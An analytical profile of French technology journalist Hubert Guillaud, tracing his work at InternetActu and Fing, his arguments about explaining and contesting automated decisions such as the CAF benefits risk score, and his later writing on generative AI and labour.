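# Hubert Guillaud: from InternetActu to Dans les algorithmes

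## Editing InternetActu at Fing

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about digital technology and its effects on society. For more than a decade he was editor-in-chief of InternetActu.net, the online publication of the Fondation internet nouvelle génération (Fing), a French association that studied and encouraged new uses of digital technology. He held the post by about 2009, when InternetActu partnered with the website of the newspaper *Le Monde*. In January 2016 he wrote the article behind NosSystèmes ("our systems"), Fing's project on the social effects of algorithms. He had left the editorship by April 2022, and that October he published *Coincés dans Zoom*, a book on who profits from remote working. After InternetActu he founded the site and newsletter *Dans les algorithmes*, and in 2025 La Fabrique published his book *Les algorithmes contre la société*.

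Two terms recur throughout this work. An algorithm is, roughly, a recipe that a computer can carry out. The French administration's official definition, from an order of 27 June 1989 quoted by the jurist Guglielmi, is the study of how to solve problems through sequences of elementary operations, following a defined process that arrives at a solution. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, such as refusing a loan or picking which households a benefits office will check. The definition includes decisions that software "largely" determines because an official often signs at the end of a process that the software has already settled.

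### Fing and the InternetActu title

A team of entrepreneurs and experts created Fing in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst. In Fing's *Rapport moral 2019* (2020), its general delegate, Jacques-François Marchandise, recalled that users at the time connected by telephone modem and had almost no wifi. He wrote that people in the field could say which technologies would arrive over the next few years but knew nothing of what society would do with them, and that Fing's founders wanted to understand this and try to anticipate it. An undated English brochure from Fing describes a more commercial aim of detecting, fostering and promoting innovation in digital services and uses. Fing's work fits both descriptions. It published reports and ran foresight exercises, and from 2002 it also ran the Carrefour des possibles, a series of events where innovators presented early projects to professionals.

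Fing's members included companies, laboratories and local authorities. Around 2009 it had more than 165, among them BNP Paribas, EDF, France Télécom, Microsoft, the computing research institute INRIA and the ministries of education and research, according to *Hubert Guillaud*, a profile on the site of the Dutch arts organisation Mediamatic. By 2019 it had 137: 64 individuals, 25 associations, 22 small firms and start-ups, 15 local authorities and other public bodies, 6 large companies and 5 institutions of higher education or research. Fing's *Rapport moral 2018* (2019) lists Orange, La Poste, Renault and Mastercard among the members.

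InternetActu began as LMB Actu, a weekly e-mail of internet and computing news from *Le Micro Bulletin*, which the IT department of the CNRS, the French national research centre, published. In August 1999, Nÿco (1999) reported on the free-software site LinuxFr, in *LMB Actu est mort, vive Internet Actu !*, that the three-year-old weekly was becoming a Paris start-up under the name Internet Actu, "le journal sans papier". Fing later took over the title at the request of the CNRS and made it its main digital publication. This most likely happened in 2003, because Fing's own chronology lists the takeover straight after the Carrefour des possibles of 2002, and the next year on the timeline is 2003.

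InternetActu's articles also appeared outside Fing's own site. *InternetActu signe un partenariat avec LeMonde.fr* (Fing, 2009) announced an agreement with *Le Monde* in January 2009, although Fing later gave 2008 as the start of the partnership. InternetActu also had a blog at the business daily *Les Échos* and an arrangement with the news site Rue89.

InternetActu's readership is harder to establish because every figure comes from Fing or from a text that reads like Fing's publicity. The Mediamatic profile lists 70,000 professionals, and the English brochure lists more than 100,000 regular readers. In the report for 2018, Fing claimed more than 150,000 readers a month. These figures measure different things, and Fing did not explain how it counted any of them, so they can't be compared to show growth. They do suggest that the audience was much larger than the association's membership.

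### How the publication worked

InternetActu published 43 articles in 2019, written by Guillaud and Rémi Sussan, a journalist on Fing's staff, with guest contributions from Dominique Boullier, Dominique Cardon, Arthur de Grave, Irénée Régnauld and Claire Richard. Boullier and Cardon are sociologists of digital technology, a field the site reported on.

The typical article was a long synthesis of someone else's work, often work that was not available in French. In February 2019 Guillaud summarized *Custodians of the Internet*, the American researcher Tarleton Gillespie's study of how social networks moderate what people post, which had not been translated into French. In July he covered Ben Green's *The Smart Enough City*. He introduced Green as an engineer and data scientist whose background gave him every reason to believe that technology solves social problems, but whose book argues nearly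 the opposite. An article in June started from the journalist Alfred Ng's reporting that private surveillance was spreading through Ring, Amazon's video doorbell, in the richest residential districts in the United States, which do not always have the most public surveillance cameras.

Guillaud credits these people by name, and usually by Twitter handle, before he says anything of his own, which lets readers check his sources. The drawback is that French readers who knew Gillespie or Green only through InternetActu saw only what Guillaud selected from their work, and much of the evidence concerned American cities, platforms and law.

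Besides seeking out foreign books, Guillaud asked in a June 2019 article whether France needed a community of technology critics or more struggles over particular technologies. Technology criticism ("technocritique" in French) is writing that examines whom a technology serves and whom it harms. The term fairly describes much of what InternetActu was publishing by 2019.

### Explicability and NosSystèmes

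On 14 November 2019 Guillaud published "De l'explicabilité des systèmes", with a subtitle on what is at stake in explaining automated decisions. Fing listed it among the most read or most commented articles of the year. Explicability means being able to tell the person affected how and why a system reached its result. Guillaud begins with the etymology of "explain", which is to unfold, and so to bring out the ambiguities hidden in the folds. He adds that to explain is also to open, in all the senses the word has acquired in computing, and to unpack, which means taking off the wrapping and laying out the difficulties inside. A tidy summary that hid a system's awkward choices would not meet this standard.

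He had used the same image two years earlier, in work for NosSystèmes. The SGMAP, the government secretariat for modernising public services, supported the project, whose first test case was Admission post-bac (APB), the platform that allocated higher education places to school leavers. Guillaud and his Fing colleague Thierry Marcou presented the project's proposals in a set of slides, *Rendre la complexité intelligible ou de la régulation des algorithmes* (2017). They chose the word "systems" on purpose. Artificial intelligence, they wrote, is a tree that should not hide the forest, which includes scoring, airline-style pricing and quite ordinary software. The project's principle was that nobody may administer the world in a way its inhabitants cannot understand, and it aimed to give the calculations back to "the calculated".

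Guillaud and Marcou distinguish describing a procedure from giving reasons, so they do not count a list of the steps a program went through as an explanation. They draw on the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who insists on transparency about purposes and argues that an institution cannot justify a decision without giving its causes in a form people can follow. From this, Guillaud and Marcou derive three duties.

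The operator of a system must first teach people how it works in general: which data and examples feed it, which parameters it takes into account, and what its owners have asked it to optimise. The operator must then make the particular calculation understandable to the person concerned. Guillaud and Marcou's example is the page where Google or Facebook shows users the advertising categories assigned to them. Users can delete a category there but can seldom add or change one, and they learn what the company knows about them but not what the calculation is for. Finally, the operator must tell people when software has computed a price or a decision, and no automated system should pass itself off as a human being.

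Researchers have tried to make deep learning models interpretable since the technology took off in the mid-2010s, and *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025) describes a vast range of methods. Guillaud and Marcou argue that what nobody can explain cannot be discussed with society, so a lack of interpretability "is not an option". This is coherent as a rule about which systems an institution may use on people, and it does not depend on the state of the research. But they also claim that explaining a system does not reduce its quality or robustness, and their support for this is weak. They quote the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who points out that learning machines stay within the categories and goals that humans set for them. This shows that someone can always state the goal, but not that a model simple enough to explain will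 perform as well as one that is not.

Guillaud and Marcou also hope explanation will restore trust, which raises a similar difficulty. They cite a finding that people trust algorithms more when they can adjust the variables, even variables that have no effect on the model. If so, a company could raise trust by adding a slider that does nothing. The finding supports giving people some control over a system, but it is also a reason not to use trust as a measure of understanding.

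Explicability was one of five proposals, and the others cover what it leaves out. On responsibility, Guillaud and Marcou observe that systems are never responsible because, to begin with, nobody can reach them. They want a mandatory alert button with a stated response time, and they suggest labelling projects by the share of the budget spent on human contact with users. They also sketch a scale for rating systems, from level 0, where the user finds no help, to level 6, where the user can contest the result, have it changed and receive compensation. Another proposal, which they call playability, is to let people try different inputs and see what changes, as they already do with route planners.

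The most original of the five is symmetry, which means that people whom a system calculates should have access to the same information as those who do the calculating. The slides quote Cardon as saying that we don't know how a system has calculated us or to whom it has compared us. They also give an example from the writer Adam Clair. A lender's software infers a low income from a postcode and lowers the applicant's score. The lower score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the defaults then confirm the postcode's bad score. An accurate explanation of an applicant's own score might not reveal this loop.

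French law had just moved some way in this direction. A decree of 14 March 2017 requires an administration that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing to tell the person, on request and in intelligible form, how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, which data it used and from where, which parameters it applied to the person's situation and with what weight, and which operations it carried out. Secrets protected by law are exempt. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, from the French data-protection authority CNIL, explains that European data-protection law also entitles people to useful information about the logic of automated decisions and their intended consequences. Guillaud and Marcou welcomed the decree as the beginning of a right of access to the processing itself. However, people receive this information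 only if they ask for it, and the four items do not cover the other people in the ranking.

The results of NosSystèmes are less clear. In 2018 the team moved on from APB to other public algorithms, and by 2019 it was developing tools for organisations to assess the social impact of their own systems. For 2018 Fing lists two articles, a dossier and a contribution to the report on artificial intelligence that the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani wrote for the government. This list doesn't show whether any administration changed a system as a result.

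### The objection about corporate members

InternetActu belonged to Fing, an association that relied on companies. Fing's MesInfos pilot, for example, which tested ways for people to get back and use the data that organisations held about them, depended on Orange, EDF and the insurer Maif. An editor in that position can become less critical without being censored, by gradually turning criticism into advice for the people criticised.

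Fing was familiar with this criticism. In his editorial for the 2019 report, Marchandise recalls that Pièces et main d'œuvre, a collective hostile to digital technology, used to call people who worked for a responsible digital world "plantes vertes", after the potted plants in the lobbies of multinationals. He calls the collective remarkable, and jokes that in a truly dystopian future Fing might have to merge with it and take the name "Sortir du numérique" (leaving digital technology behind).

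Some of the NosSystèmes slides support the gibe. Guillaud and Marcou ask whether fair systems might give their producers a competitive advantage. They expect audits of private algorithms to remain out of reach. Mandating such audits would conflict with intellectual property, so they propose tax incentives for companies that open their systems. The last slide is an invitation to become a partner of Fing. But Guillaud and Marcou also call for a right to compensation and stronger legal protection for whistle-blowers, neither of which corporate members would obviously welcome.

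The articles are blunt enough. InternetActu wrote about Volkswagen's cheating software in 2015 and Uber's hidden methods in 2017, and one of its most viewed pieces of 2018 argued that personal data cannot be for sale. This is only fairly good evidence of independence, because none of Volkswagen, Uber or Amazon (which owns Ring) appears among Fing's members for 2018, and a French association risks little by attacking a foreign platform. An article on Orange or La Poste would be a better test.

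In November and December 2020, Guillaud published "Coincés dans Zoom" ("stuck in Zoom"), a four-part series on videoconferencing. He asks why organisations use the tool so heavily if it works so badly. In the third part, he finds in it a management culture that mirrors the authoritarian health policies of the lockdowns, a criticism that could apply to any large employer among Fing's members.

Fing as a whole was also growing more critical. From July 2018 it worked on RESET, a programme to decide what kind of digital technology people want and then form coalitions to get it. In the 2019 report Fing's president, Philippe Lemoine, complains of domination by stock-market giants, the exploitation of an online proletariat and the waste of energy. But RESET works through coalitions of users, designers and the organisations that commission their systems. Fing's *Rapport d'étape*, a progress report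 written after two years, describes the first coalitions and a timetable that had to change as new laws and other groups' work overtook it. A programme that invites companies to take part does not answer someone who thinks they should be excluded. The objection therefore has some force against Fing's remedies, which mostly depend on the goodwill of those who run the systems, but much less against the diagnosis in InternetActu's articles.

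### The end of InternetActu

InternetActu published fewer articles each year before it stopped, falling from 127 in 2018 to 43 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. In 2018 it also ran 47 short posts pointing to reading elsewhere. Fing's *Rapport moral 2020*, dated June 2021, still lists Guillaud as editor-in-chief but does not include Sussan in the 2020 team.

Fing's income dropped from about €1.22 million in 2019 to €787,000 in 2020, and its deficit grew from about €83,000 to €148,000. Praxor, the auditor, certified the accounts in its *Rapport du Commissaire aux Comptes sur les comptes annuels*, signed on 13 August 2021, but drew attention to significant uncertainty about whether the association could continue. Fing's management pointed to encouraging prospects for 2021 and a state-guaranteed loan.

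Guillaud's editorship ended within the next few months. On 8 April 2022, the introduction to Souveraine Tech's interview *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022) used the past tense to describe him as the longtime editor of InternetActu and an expert at Fing. Lack of money is the most likely reason, but that is an inference from the accounts, and the auditor was assessing the whole association, not its publication. The caption to Porlan's photograph of him from that November, *Hubert Guillaud, journaliste spécialiste des systèmes techniques et numériques* (2022), gave his latest book as *Coincés dans Zoom*, which continued the subject of his last big series.

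## The case against automated decisions, from the 2022 interview to the 2025 book

Guillaud's book *Coincés dans Zoom*, published in October 2022, has a subtitle about who profits from remote working. In its summary of the book, the publisher FYP writes that videoconferencing did not make meetings more efficient and mainly spared privileged occupational groups the strain of travelling, while other employees complained of "Zoom fatigue" and pupils sat through long stretches of video calls. FYP also predicts a new wave of uberisation, under the slogan "L'ubérisé, c'est vous !" (the uberised worker is you).

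These two claims are hard to reconcile, because someone whose job spares them the commute is not obviously the next delivery rider. They are compatible only if the privilege is temporary, because an employer can closely measure work done entirely on a screen and buy it by the task. Guillaud had described this mechanism in his April 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech. Platforms measure couriers' time and movements as finely as they can, fares collapse, and the courier does not know what the customer pays. He expected the same wherever automated reporting can spread. *Réinventer les réunions à l'heure du numérique*, a text on the site of the engineering school Mines Paris that cites Guillaud's 2020 series, offers some outside support on meetings. It reports that meetings during the lockdowns became more frequent and drew more participants, but also became shorter. These changes do not show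 who profits.

Porlan's November 2022 caption describes Guillaud as an editorialist as well as a journalist. The April interview fits that description, because he still cites other people's books throughout but uses them to make a general argument of his own.

### The argument of the 2022 interview

Guillaud's case starts from economics. Software can process huge volumes at almost no cost per item, so a company can live on a hundredth of a euro per customer if it has enough customers and automates the whole chain. He concludes that those who deploy digital systems do so to find new economies of scale, and that technology is never neutral but always serves ideologies. His examples, mostly Uber and the large American platforms, support the narrower claim that systems serve the purposes of whoever pays for them, but don't show that every system serves the same purpose. Guillaud himself says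 in the interview that net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all content alike, has held up rather well.

His next premise is that calculation leaves out values such as justice and liberty. Civil liberties, he says, are not among the parameters of facial recognition or predictive policing systems, however accurate they are. This goes further than the familiar complaint about biased data, because a facial recognition system that never made a mistake would still not take into account whether the police should identify people at a demonstration. People do seem to put values into calculations, since a benefit scale that pays more to lone parents expresses a view of justice. Guillaud can accept this objection, because parliament chose the scale before anyone computed the payments.

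Guillaud's third premise is that there is an unsustainable imbalance between those who produce and influence technology and those who suffer its consequences. This premise is the easiest to check against cases. The year before, he had cited the Netherlands, where an automated benefits system led the authorities to wrongly accuse some 26,000 families of fraud.

He concludes that political answers should always come before technical ones, and that as soon as anyone proposes a technical solution, we should tell ourselves it is a bad answer. He adds that whatever is done without people is done against them, and that if people need educating about something, it is because nobody asked them to look at the problem in the first place.

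This is a sharp change from 2017, when he and Marcou argued that a system's operators had a first duty to teach people how it works. His position had already changed when Berthier (2021) interviewed him for the Belgian magazine *Agir par la culture*, while he was still editor of InternetActu. In the interview, *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*, Guillaud worries about explanations that answer nothing because they are partial or useless, and about a transparency that nobody can follow because the calculation keeps changing. He also dismisses "alternumérisme", the hope for a better and better-regulated digital world, as a reformism that has changed nothing. That description fits Fing's RESET programme quite well, so he was criticising his own employer's approach.

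Guillaud still sees some role for explanation. In 2022 he says that debates about technology must be informed because the technologies are complicated. But he now thinks people need the explanation when they are deciding whether to have a system, not only after it has scored them.

### Surveillance and control

Guillaud told Souveraine Tech that control had replaced surveillance, "une menace réelle mais distante" (a real but distant threat), as the main problem. Surveillance here means watching people or collecting data about them, and control means using that data to refuse them entry, a service or money. His example was France's Covid health pass, which people had to show to enter a restaurant or cinema. He had told Berthier that before the pass, people without digital access were shut out only of the digital world.

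The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Limits on data collection protect people against surveillance, but someone whose benefit has stopped needs a reason, an official to talk to and a way to appeal, even if every record in the file is lawful and correct.

In practice, though, surveillance can lead to decisions about benefits. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital-rights association, went to court over the exchange of information between the police and the welfare administrations. It says the police trigger several thousand benefit checks a year, and that a suspicion is enough to trigger one. A former inspector told the association that colleagues commonly phone police contacts to ask what the files hold on a claimant. The inspector also said that colleagues noted the number plates of cars outside a house and had the police identify the owners, to find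 out whether a woman claiming as a single person really lived alone. This account comes from a single witness speaking to a campaigning organisation, but the practice it describes is a very old kind of surveillance that can lead to a claimant's payments being stopped.

Guillaud made a similar point in 2022, when he said that the number of officials who can consult other bodies' files through one-to-one agreements was a bigger problem than the total interconnection of files. La Quadrature du Net is now attacking the protocols meant to regulate this kind of access.

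### The family benefits score

His main example of control is the CAF, the family benefits offices. He takes the facts from a February 2022 report by the association Changer de Cap. The CAF ran 32 million checks in 2020, a volume he calls disproportionate to the money recovered. The offices give families a risk score that mainly affects the poorest, and do not tell claimants the score or how they calculate it. In three quarters of the cases that Changer de Cap observed, a check led the CAF to suspend all the family's benefits, not just the one under examination.

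An explanatory note from the Cnaf, the national fund that heads the local offices, distinguishes several ways of picking files to check. Some are picked because the computer system, a member of staff or an outside partner notices an inconsistency. Others are picked by a risk rating, which is where the score is used. Guillaud says that a change in income of €50 or €100 sets off an automatic check, which sounds like the first route. He then moves straight on to the score. The score did not select 32 million families, although a reader could easily suppose from this passage that it did. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* uses the same number for the people, more than 32 million, whose data the algorithm analyses every month.

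According to that campaign page, being poor, receiving minimum benefits, being unemployed and living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood all raise the score, which the Cnaf recalculates on the first of each month. These factors support Guillaud's claim about whom the score targets.

The three-quarters figure is weaker evidence, because Guillaud does not say how Changer de Cap found its cases. People whose check ended without trouble have little reason to contact an association, so the figure probably overstates how often checks cut off a whole family's income. The cases can't give a rate for all checks, but they can show that such suspensions happen and extend to benefits nobody had questioned, which is already considerable support for an argument about who bears the harm.

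Changer de Cap and another collective, Stop Contrôles, also alerted La Quadrature du Net to the algorithm in 2022, and the matter went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. The complaint, put online by the social workers' association ANAS, argues first that the processing is by its nature indirectly discriminatory, because criteria that look neutral weigh more heavily on protected groups. Its fallback arguments are that some criteria discriminate directly and, failing that, that the system has no legal basis. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, the national rights ombudsman, sent the court observations that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirm the discrimination. The parties were still exchanging written arguments in early 2026.

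### How the Cnaf has answered

For years the Cnaf kept the workings of the score secret. A memo from the union CGT Finances quotes the justification that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to get round them. On 15 January 2026 the Cnaf published the source code of a new version, which the offices began using that month. Five days later, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court, it was still defending the secrecy of the contested version, without mentioning that it had just published the new one. The Cnaf would be unlikely to have published the criteria of the model now in use if doing so helped fraudsters.

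Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the new model together with an ethics committee and a charter. In the committee's minutes for June 2025, the Cnaf's director defends the practice of checking claimants. He argues that fraud weakens the system at the expense of those who need it, and that its victims sometimes include claimants whose identities have been stolen. The Cnaf also reports that checks in 2025 found €1.27 billion wrongly paid because of claimants' errors. This is a serious but incomplete reply to the charge of disproportion, because the figure mixes honest mistakes with fraud, covers checks of every kind, and includes money that has not necessarily been recovered.

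Other changes address claimants' experience more directly. The Cnaf (2026) planned to lengthen the minimum gap between two checks from 12 or 18 months to 24, starting in March 2026. It also expected to move staff towards checks selected by the score, because a reform has made many of the others obsolete. Households can therefore expect fewer repeat checks, but the score will have more influence on who is checked.

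Publishing the code also gives critics something definite to dispute. But La Quadrature du Net answered that transparency alone is not enough, and by Guillaud's reasoning it can't be, because claimants can see from the code that poverty raises the score but can't determine from it whether poverty should.

### Should a technical solution always count as a bad answer?

Automatic payment of unclaimed benefits is a hard case for Guillaud's rule. The charity Secours catholique estimates that, on average, 30% of people who qualify for a benefit never apply for it, a figure Guillaud himself quoted to Berthier. If the state already knows that a family qualifies, software that pays the money helps the people he most wants to protect, and they lose that money for every month spent presuming the solution wrong. Automatic payment also wouldn't introduce computers to this area, since the French administration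 has used systems to calculate benefits and taxes for sixty years, as a speaker told the Assemblée nationale.

Guillaud had proposed something similar in 2021, when he asked why nobody was automating aid, and why there were systems to track benefits to the last cent but none to help people claim what they are due. He said the efficiency of a welfare service should rest on its generosity and how many people it reaches, not on the overpayments it recovers. He can't mean the rule literally, because his own proposal would break it. The proposal does fit a weaker version, in which a system's purpose is decided in public before anyone considers whether to use software. Automatic payment meets that condition. A score used to find overpayments might meet it too, if parliament had debated its purpose and method, which is perhaps why he preferred the stronger wording.

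A French reform partly supports the stronger wording. Since March 2025 the CAF have pre-filled claimants' quarterly income declarations for the minimum income (RSA) and the top-up paid to low earners. Payment is still not automatic, because people must apply and confirm the figures. By the Cnaf's count, claimants confirm 96% of declarations without asking for a change, and a report from the Assemblée nationale describes the simplification as incomplete. Claimants can report a figure they think is wrong. But according to the Cnaf ethics committee's minutes for October 2025, households that report an income at least €150 below the pre-filled figure in two or more declarations become 2.9 times as likely to be among the files selected for checking by the score.

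The Cnaf does this because such reports are rare and most of them are mistaken, but a household whose correction is accurate is still rated a higher risk. A measure meant to help people get the right amount therefore also gives a reason to suspect them. Fully automatic payment would need even more data about income and household, which could be used in the same way. Guillaud's suspicion is therefore better aimed at how a system's data is later used than at technical solutions as such.

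The Cnaf now says that the score should also find money owed to claimants. This partly meets his 2021 request, but the score can't help people who never applied, because they have no file.

### Proof of harmlessness before release

At the end of the 2022 interview, Guillaud calls for a law that would make technology companies prove that they cause no damage. At present, he says, citizens have to prove the harm, and by the time anyone talks about regulation, years later, the companies have moved on. Pharmaceutical companies, by contrast, must first show that there is no danger.

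The comparison slightly overstates what medicine requires. Regulators approve drugs with known dangers if the benefit outweighs them for a stated illness and dose. Nobody could prove that a benefits score, or a telephone, is harmless. Guillaud can borrow the burden of proof from medicine, but with a standard that someone could meet. The harm a score does also depends on the office that uses it, whereas a pill has the same composition in every pharmacy. The same score would do much less damage if the CAF kept paying benefits during a check. The proof would therefore have to cover the procedure as well as the software, and public bodies as well as companies would have to provide it, since the interview's main example comes from the public sector.

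The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly does what Guillaud wanted by placing duties on developers before release. It treats as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and assess its conformity before putting it into use. But the Act requires the developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level, not to prove the system harmless, and for most systems of this kind the developer carries out the assessment alone, whereas a drug maker cannot approve its own drug. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year, which supports Guillaud's complaint that regulation arrives late.

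Random checks would be a better test, and the idea has come up inside the Cnaf. In November 2025 a working group of its ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has advised against targeting models since 2017, and that following this advice would mean choosing files at random or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously. According to the Cnaf's minutes, a debate on random checks will be hard to avoid. Such checks would avoid singling out the poor. Even a small random sample would also show how common errors are among people with low scores, and nobody can say what the targeting achieves without knowing that.

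The point applies beyond the CAF. Jonniaux (2026), in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*, reports that the public employment service is testing an algorithm, trained on 60,000 checks, that sorts jobseekers' files by 26 criteria. Unless inspectors chose whom to check at random, the algorithm has learned partly from their choices about whom to suspect.

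Guillaud himself doubts that such rules work. He told Berthier that French law allows the police to use facial recognition only in cases of "absolute necessity", yet they use it more than a thousand times a day. He considered legal, technical, economic and ethical remedies and found none sufficient. He said that prohibition was the one remedy that had hardly been tried. This led him to the idea of "dénumériser", taking some activities off computers, though he admitted that it is difficult to say which ones and how.

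### *Les algorithmes contre la société*

Guillaud had been writing about welfare and calculation for at least seven years when *Les algorithmes contre la société* came out in 2025. His InternetActu article "L'austérité est un algorithme" dates from 6 February 2018. An essay on ANAS's site cites it, so the argument had reached people in social work well before the book. The book's title also recalls the claim at the end of the 2022 interview that a technology made without people is made against them, though the title refers to society as a whole.

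A year later the book's publisher, La Fabrique, brought out *La sommation technologique*, an essay that raises a difficulty for this line of criticism. In it, Irénée Régnauld, who had written for InternetActu in 2019, takes up a distinction between functionalist criticism, which holds that a technology does not work, and normative criticism, which holds that it is unjust or takes away people's autonomy, whether it works or not. Régnauld thinks some functionalist criticism is already no longer relevant, because people use these systems on a huge scale and the systems are reshaping their jobs.

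Some of Guillaud's objections depend on the systems failing. He says that video surveillance "ne produit rien" (produces nothing), and that we face calculations which are not really calculations. These objections would not apply to a better system. His objections to the CAF score mostly don't depend on failure. A more accurate score would still pick out the poor, and a family wrongly suspended would still go without money while the office corrected its mistake.

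Régnauld also criticises those whose only answer to AI is a halt or a moratorium, and wants democratic control over technology design, including a right not to digitise some activities. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, Guillaud (2026) warmly praises the essay for rejecting the simplifications of both enthusiasts and the "antitech" camp, and for getting past the powerlessness that both produce. He is reviewing a former contributor who shares his publisher, so his praise is weak independent evidence of the book's quality. It is more useful as evidence of Guillaud's own thinking, since in 2021 he had quoted *Contre l'alternumérisme*, by Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep, with approval for its view that nobody can reclaim digital technologies.

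## Dans les algorithmes and the criticism of generative AI

Guillaud probably launched *Dans les algorithmes* in 2023 or 2024. Porlan's photo caption of 26 November 2022 does not mention it. The site was running by 8 November 2024, when it published a review of a book by the columnist Thibault Prévost. Guillaud (2025) refers back to that review in *Intelligence artificielle générale*. Much of what he has published on the site since November 2024 concerns generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or other content.

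He files his articles under a few headings. He uses "Édito" for general questions, such as whether Uber-style piecework is coming to an end, and "À risque" for harm to particular groups, including migrants at borders and musicians. Under "Book-club" he reviews books, including one on the history of profiling and one on Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme. He also publishes short notes, and in one he relayed the critic Ed Zitron's mockery of managers who let AI mislead them. The site estimates that the longer pieces take between eight and seventeen minutes to read.

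Each article also shows its view count. The editorial on artificial general intelligence had passed 10,000 views within about a year, while pieces from autumn 2026 had a few hundred each in their first weeks. The count may leave out people who read the newsletter by e-mail. Even so, the numbers are small next to the readership Fing claimed for InternetActu.

Guillaud still uses the method of InternetActu. Most of his editorial *Le travail intellectuel est-il en train de devenir vain ?* (2026) consists of translated passages from an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Aaron Horwath, who is in charge of AI at a technology company. Horwath's peers talk of taking up pottery or going to live on a farm. He thinks they had made a religion of work, and could keep believing in it however pointless their reports and presentations were, because people made them together. Now AI agents, programs that carry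 out whole tasks, compile the reports and produce complete business strategies, marketing campaigns and websites. Horwath used to design the presentation that won a client, but now he writes a request and checks the result. Guillaud mainly contributes the choice of essay and, under the headline, the question of what will remain of intellectual work if the "opium" of self-fulfilment fails.

Here the reader can easily tell Horwath's arguments from Guillaud's. In other articles, Guillaud moves from quotation to paraphrase to his own opinion within a paragraph, so it takes some care to work out who is arguing what.

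### Words and gestures as raw material

The review of Frédéric Kaplan's book *Dealers de mots* contains the economic idea closest to Guillaud's own criticism. Kaplan, a researcher at the Swiss technical university EPFL, introduced the idea of linguistic capitalism in *Le Monde diplomatique* in November 2011. Guillaud (2026) explains in *Dans le capitalisme des mots* that Google made its fortune by auctioning words to advertisers and that anything with a name can be auctioned, so the company gains when people write words it can sell. Kaplan argues that Google's corrections and autocompletions steer writers towards expressions with a market value, so he describes its business as an economy of expression more than one of attention.

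Generative AI extends the same business. A company collects existing texts, preferably without paying for them, and uses them to build a writing service that it sells. According to Kaplan, this separates the economic value of a text from the labour of producing it. He defines linguistic capital in the age of language models as the total length of all token sequences to which a company has exclusive access. A token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit.

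This definition does not fit OpenAI well. The company lacked Google's store of text, so it scraped the web, as an investigation by *The Washington Post* showed. Rivals could scrape the same pages, so the text was not exclusive and would not count as capital. It still helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Guillaud also reports that models now differ more in how companies adjust and train them. If so, the amount of private text a company holds is a poor guide to its strength.

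The figures also need care. The 2020 revenue of $493 million a day, or about $180 billion a year, is Google's whole turnover, including its cloud business. Kaplan equates the more than 40 million books Google digitised with 820 million years of work, which would mean about twenty years per book.

Guillaud concludes that a few companies are seizing language and may take it away from everyone else. This makes better sense as a claim about income. Writers could charge for text partly because it was hard to write, and language models have made it much easier. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because nobody loses a word when Google sells it or OpenAI trains on it. Kaplan has a more specific fear for science, which is that if governments come to see text as a national resource, giving it away to any company will look irresponsible, and projects to open up research may close again.

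In *Employés… à se remplacer*, Guillaud (2026) describes companies that collect movements in much the same way. The article, dated 3 November, draws on *The New York Times*, *Business Insider* and *Bloomberg*. Dre Wooden, a barber near Dallas, wears a vest with five cameras while he cuts hair, and both his customers and a data company pay him. Other people then label the recordings so that developers can train robots on them. According to *Business Insider*, a platform called Shift pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for such recordings. Guillaud gives the number in the conditional, which French journalists use for claims they have not confirmed.

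Most workers in these reports have reasons to take part. Wooden is rather pleased with the arrangement. Virginia Gutierrez, who fits false nails, says the pay is above the minimum wage but far below what the data is worth to the company. Once the company has captured her skill, she says, it will no longer need her. Instawork, which supplies recording equipment, replies that robots will still need human supervision and maintenance. Consent is weaker in New Delhi, where *Bloomberg* found workers sewing shoes and sorting plastic packaging with smartphones on their foreheads. They welcomed the extra money but did not always know what the images were for.

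Guillaud's title means "employed… to replace themselves", and his subtitle refers to robots destined to replace these workers. His evidence that data is being collected is much stronger than his evidence that workers are being replaced. A platform pays the 35,000 people, and nobody in the article has yet lost a job to a robot trained on their movements. Guillaud himself reports that companies don't know how much data they need, that video alone may not be enough, and that one robotics-data start-up, Eidon AI, closed because its margins were too thin. He adds that many humanoid robots depend on remote operators. Avatar Robotics hires many of its operators in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines at $5 to $20 an hour. Its head compares the work to playing a video game for eight hours, but other operators report that it causes them pain.

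Robots are improving, though. Later in November, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but it narrows the gap that *Business Insider* described between impressive demonstrations and a reliable eight-hour factory shift. Gutierrez's complaint about a single payment for a skill that a company can then use indefinitely also matters more as the robots improve.

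### Supporters at the top, opponents at the bottom

In interviews with Berthier in 2021 and Souveraine Tech in 2022, Guillaud described digital technology as serving capital. In his editorial of 15 October, *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) shifts his focus from the technology's owners to its supporters. He first admits that his view of the world is sometimes a little binary. He then writes that people in favour of AI belong almost exclusively to the highest occupational categories, "jusqu'à la caricature" (to the point of caricature), while those who mobilise against it seem to come from elsewhere in society.

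He bases this on what he sees in the places he passes through. A few months earlier, audiences were booing speakers who praised AI. He now sees cold anger, tears and shouting, and people at the top who answer that everyone must adapt. He suggests that AI has become the ideology of the upper classes, a neutral and innovative-sounding cover for capitalism, imperialism and authoritarianism, which have become much harder to defend openly. This is his own idea, and he phrases it as a comparison, "comme si" (as if).

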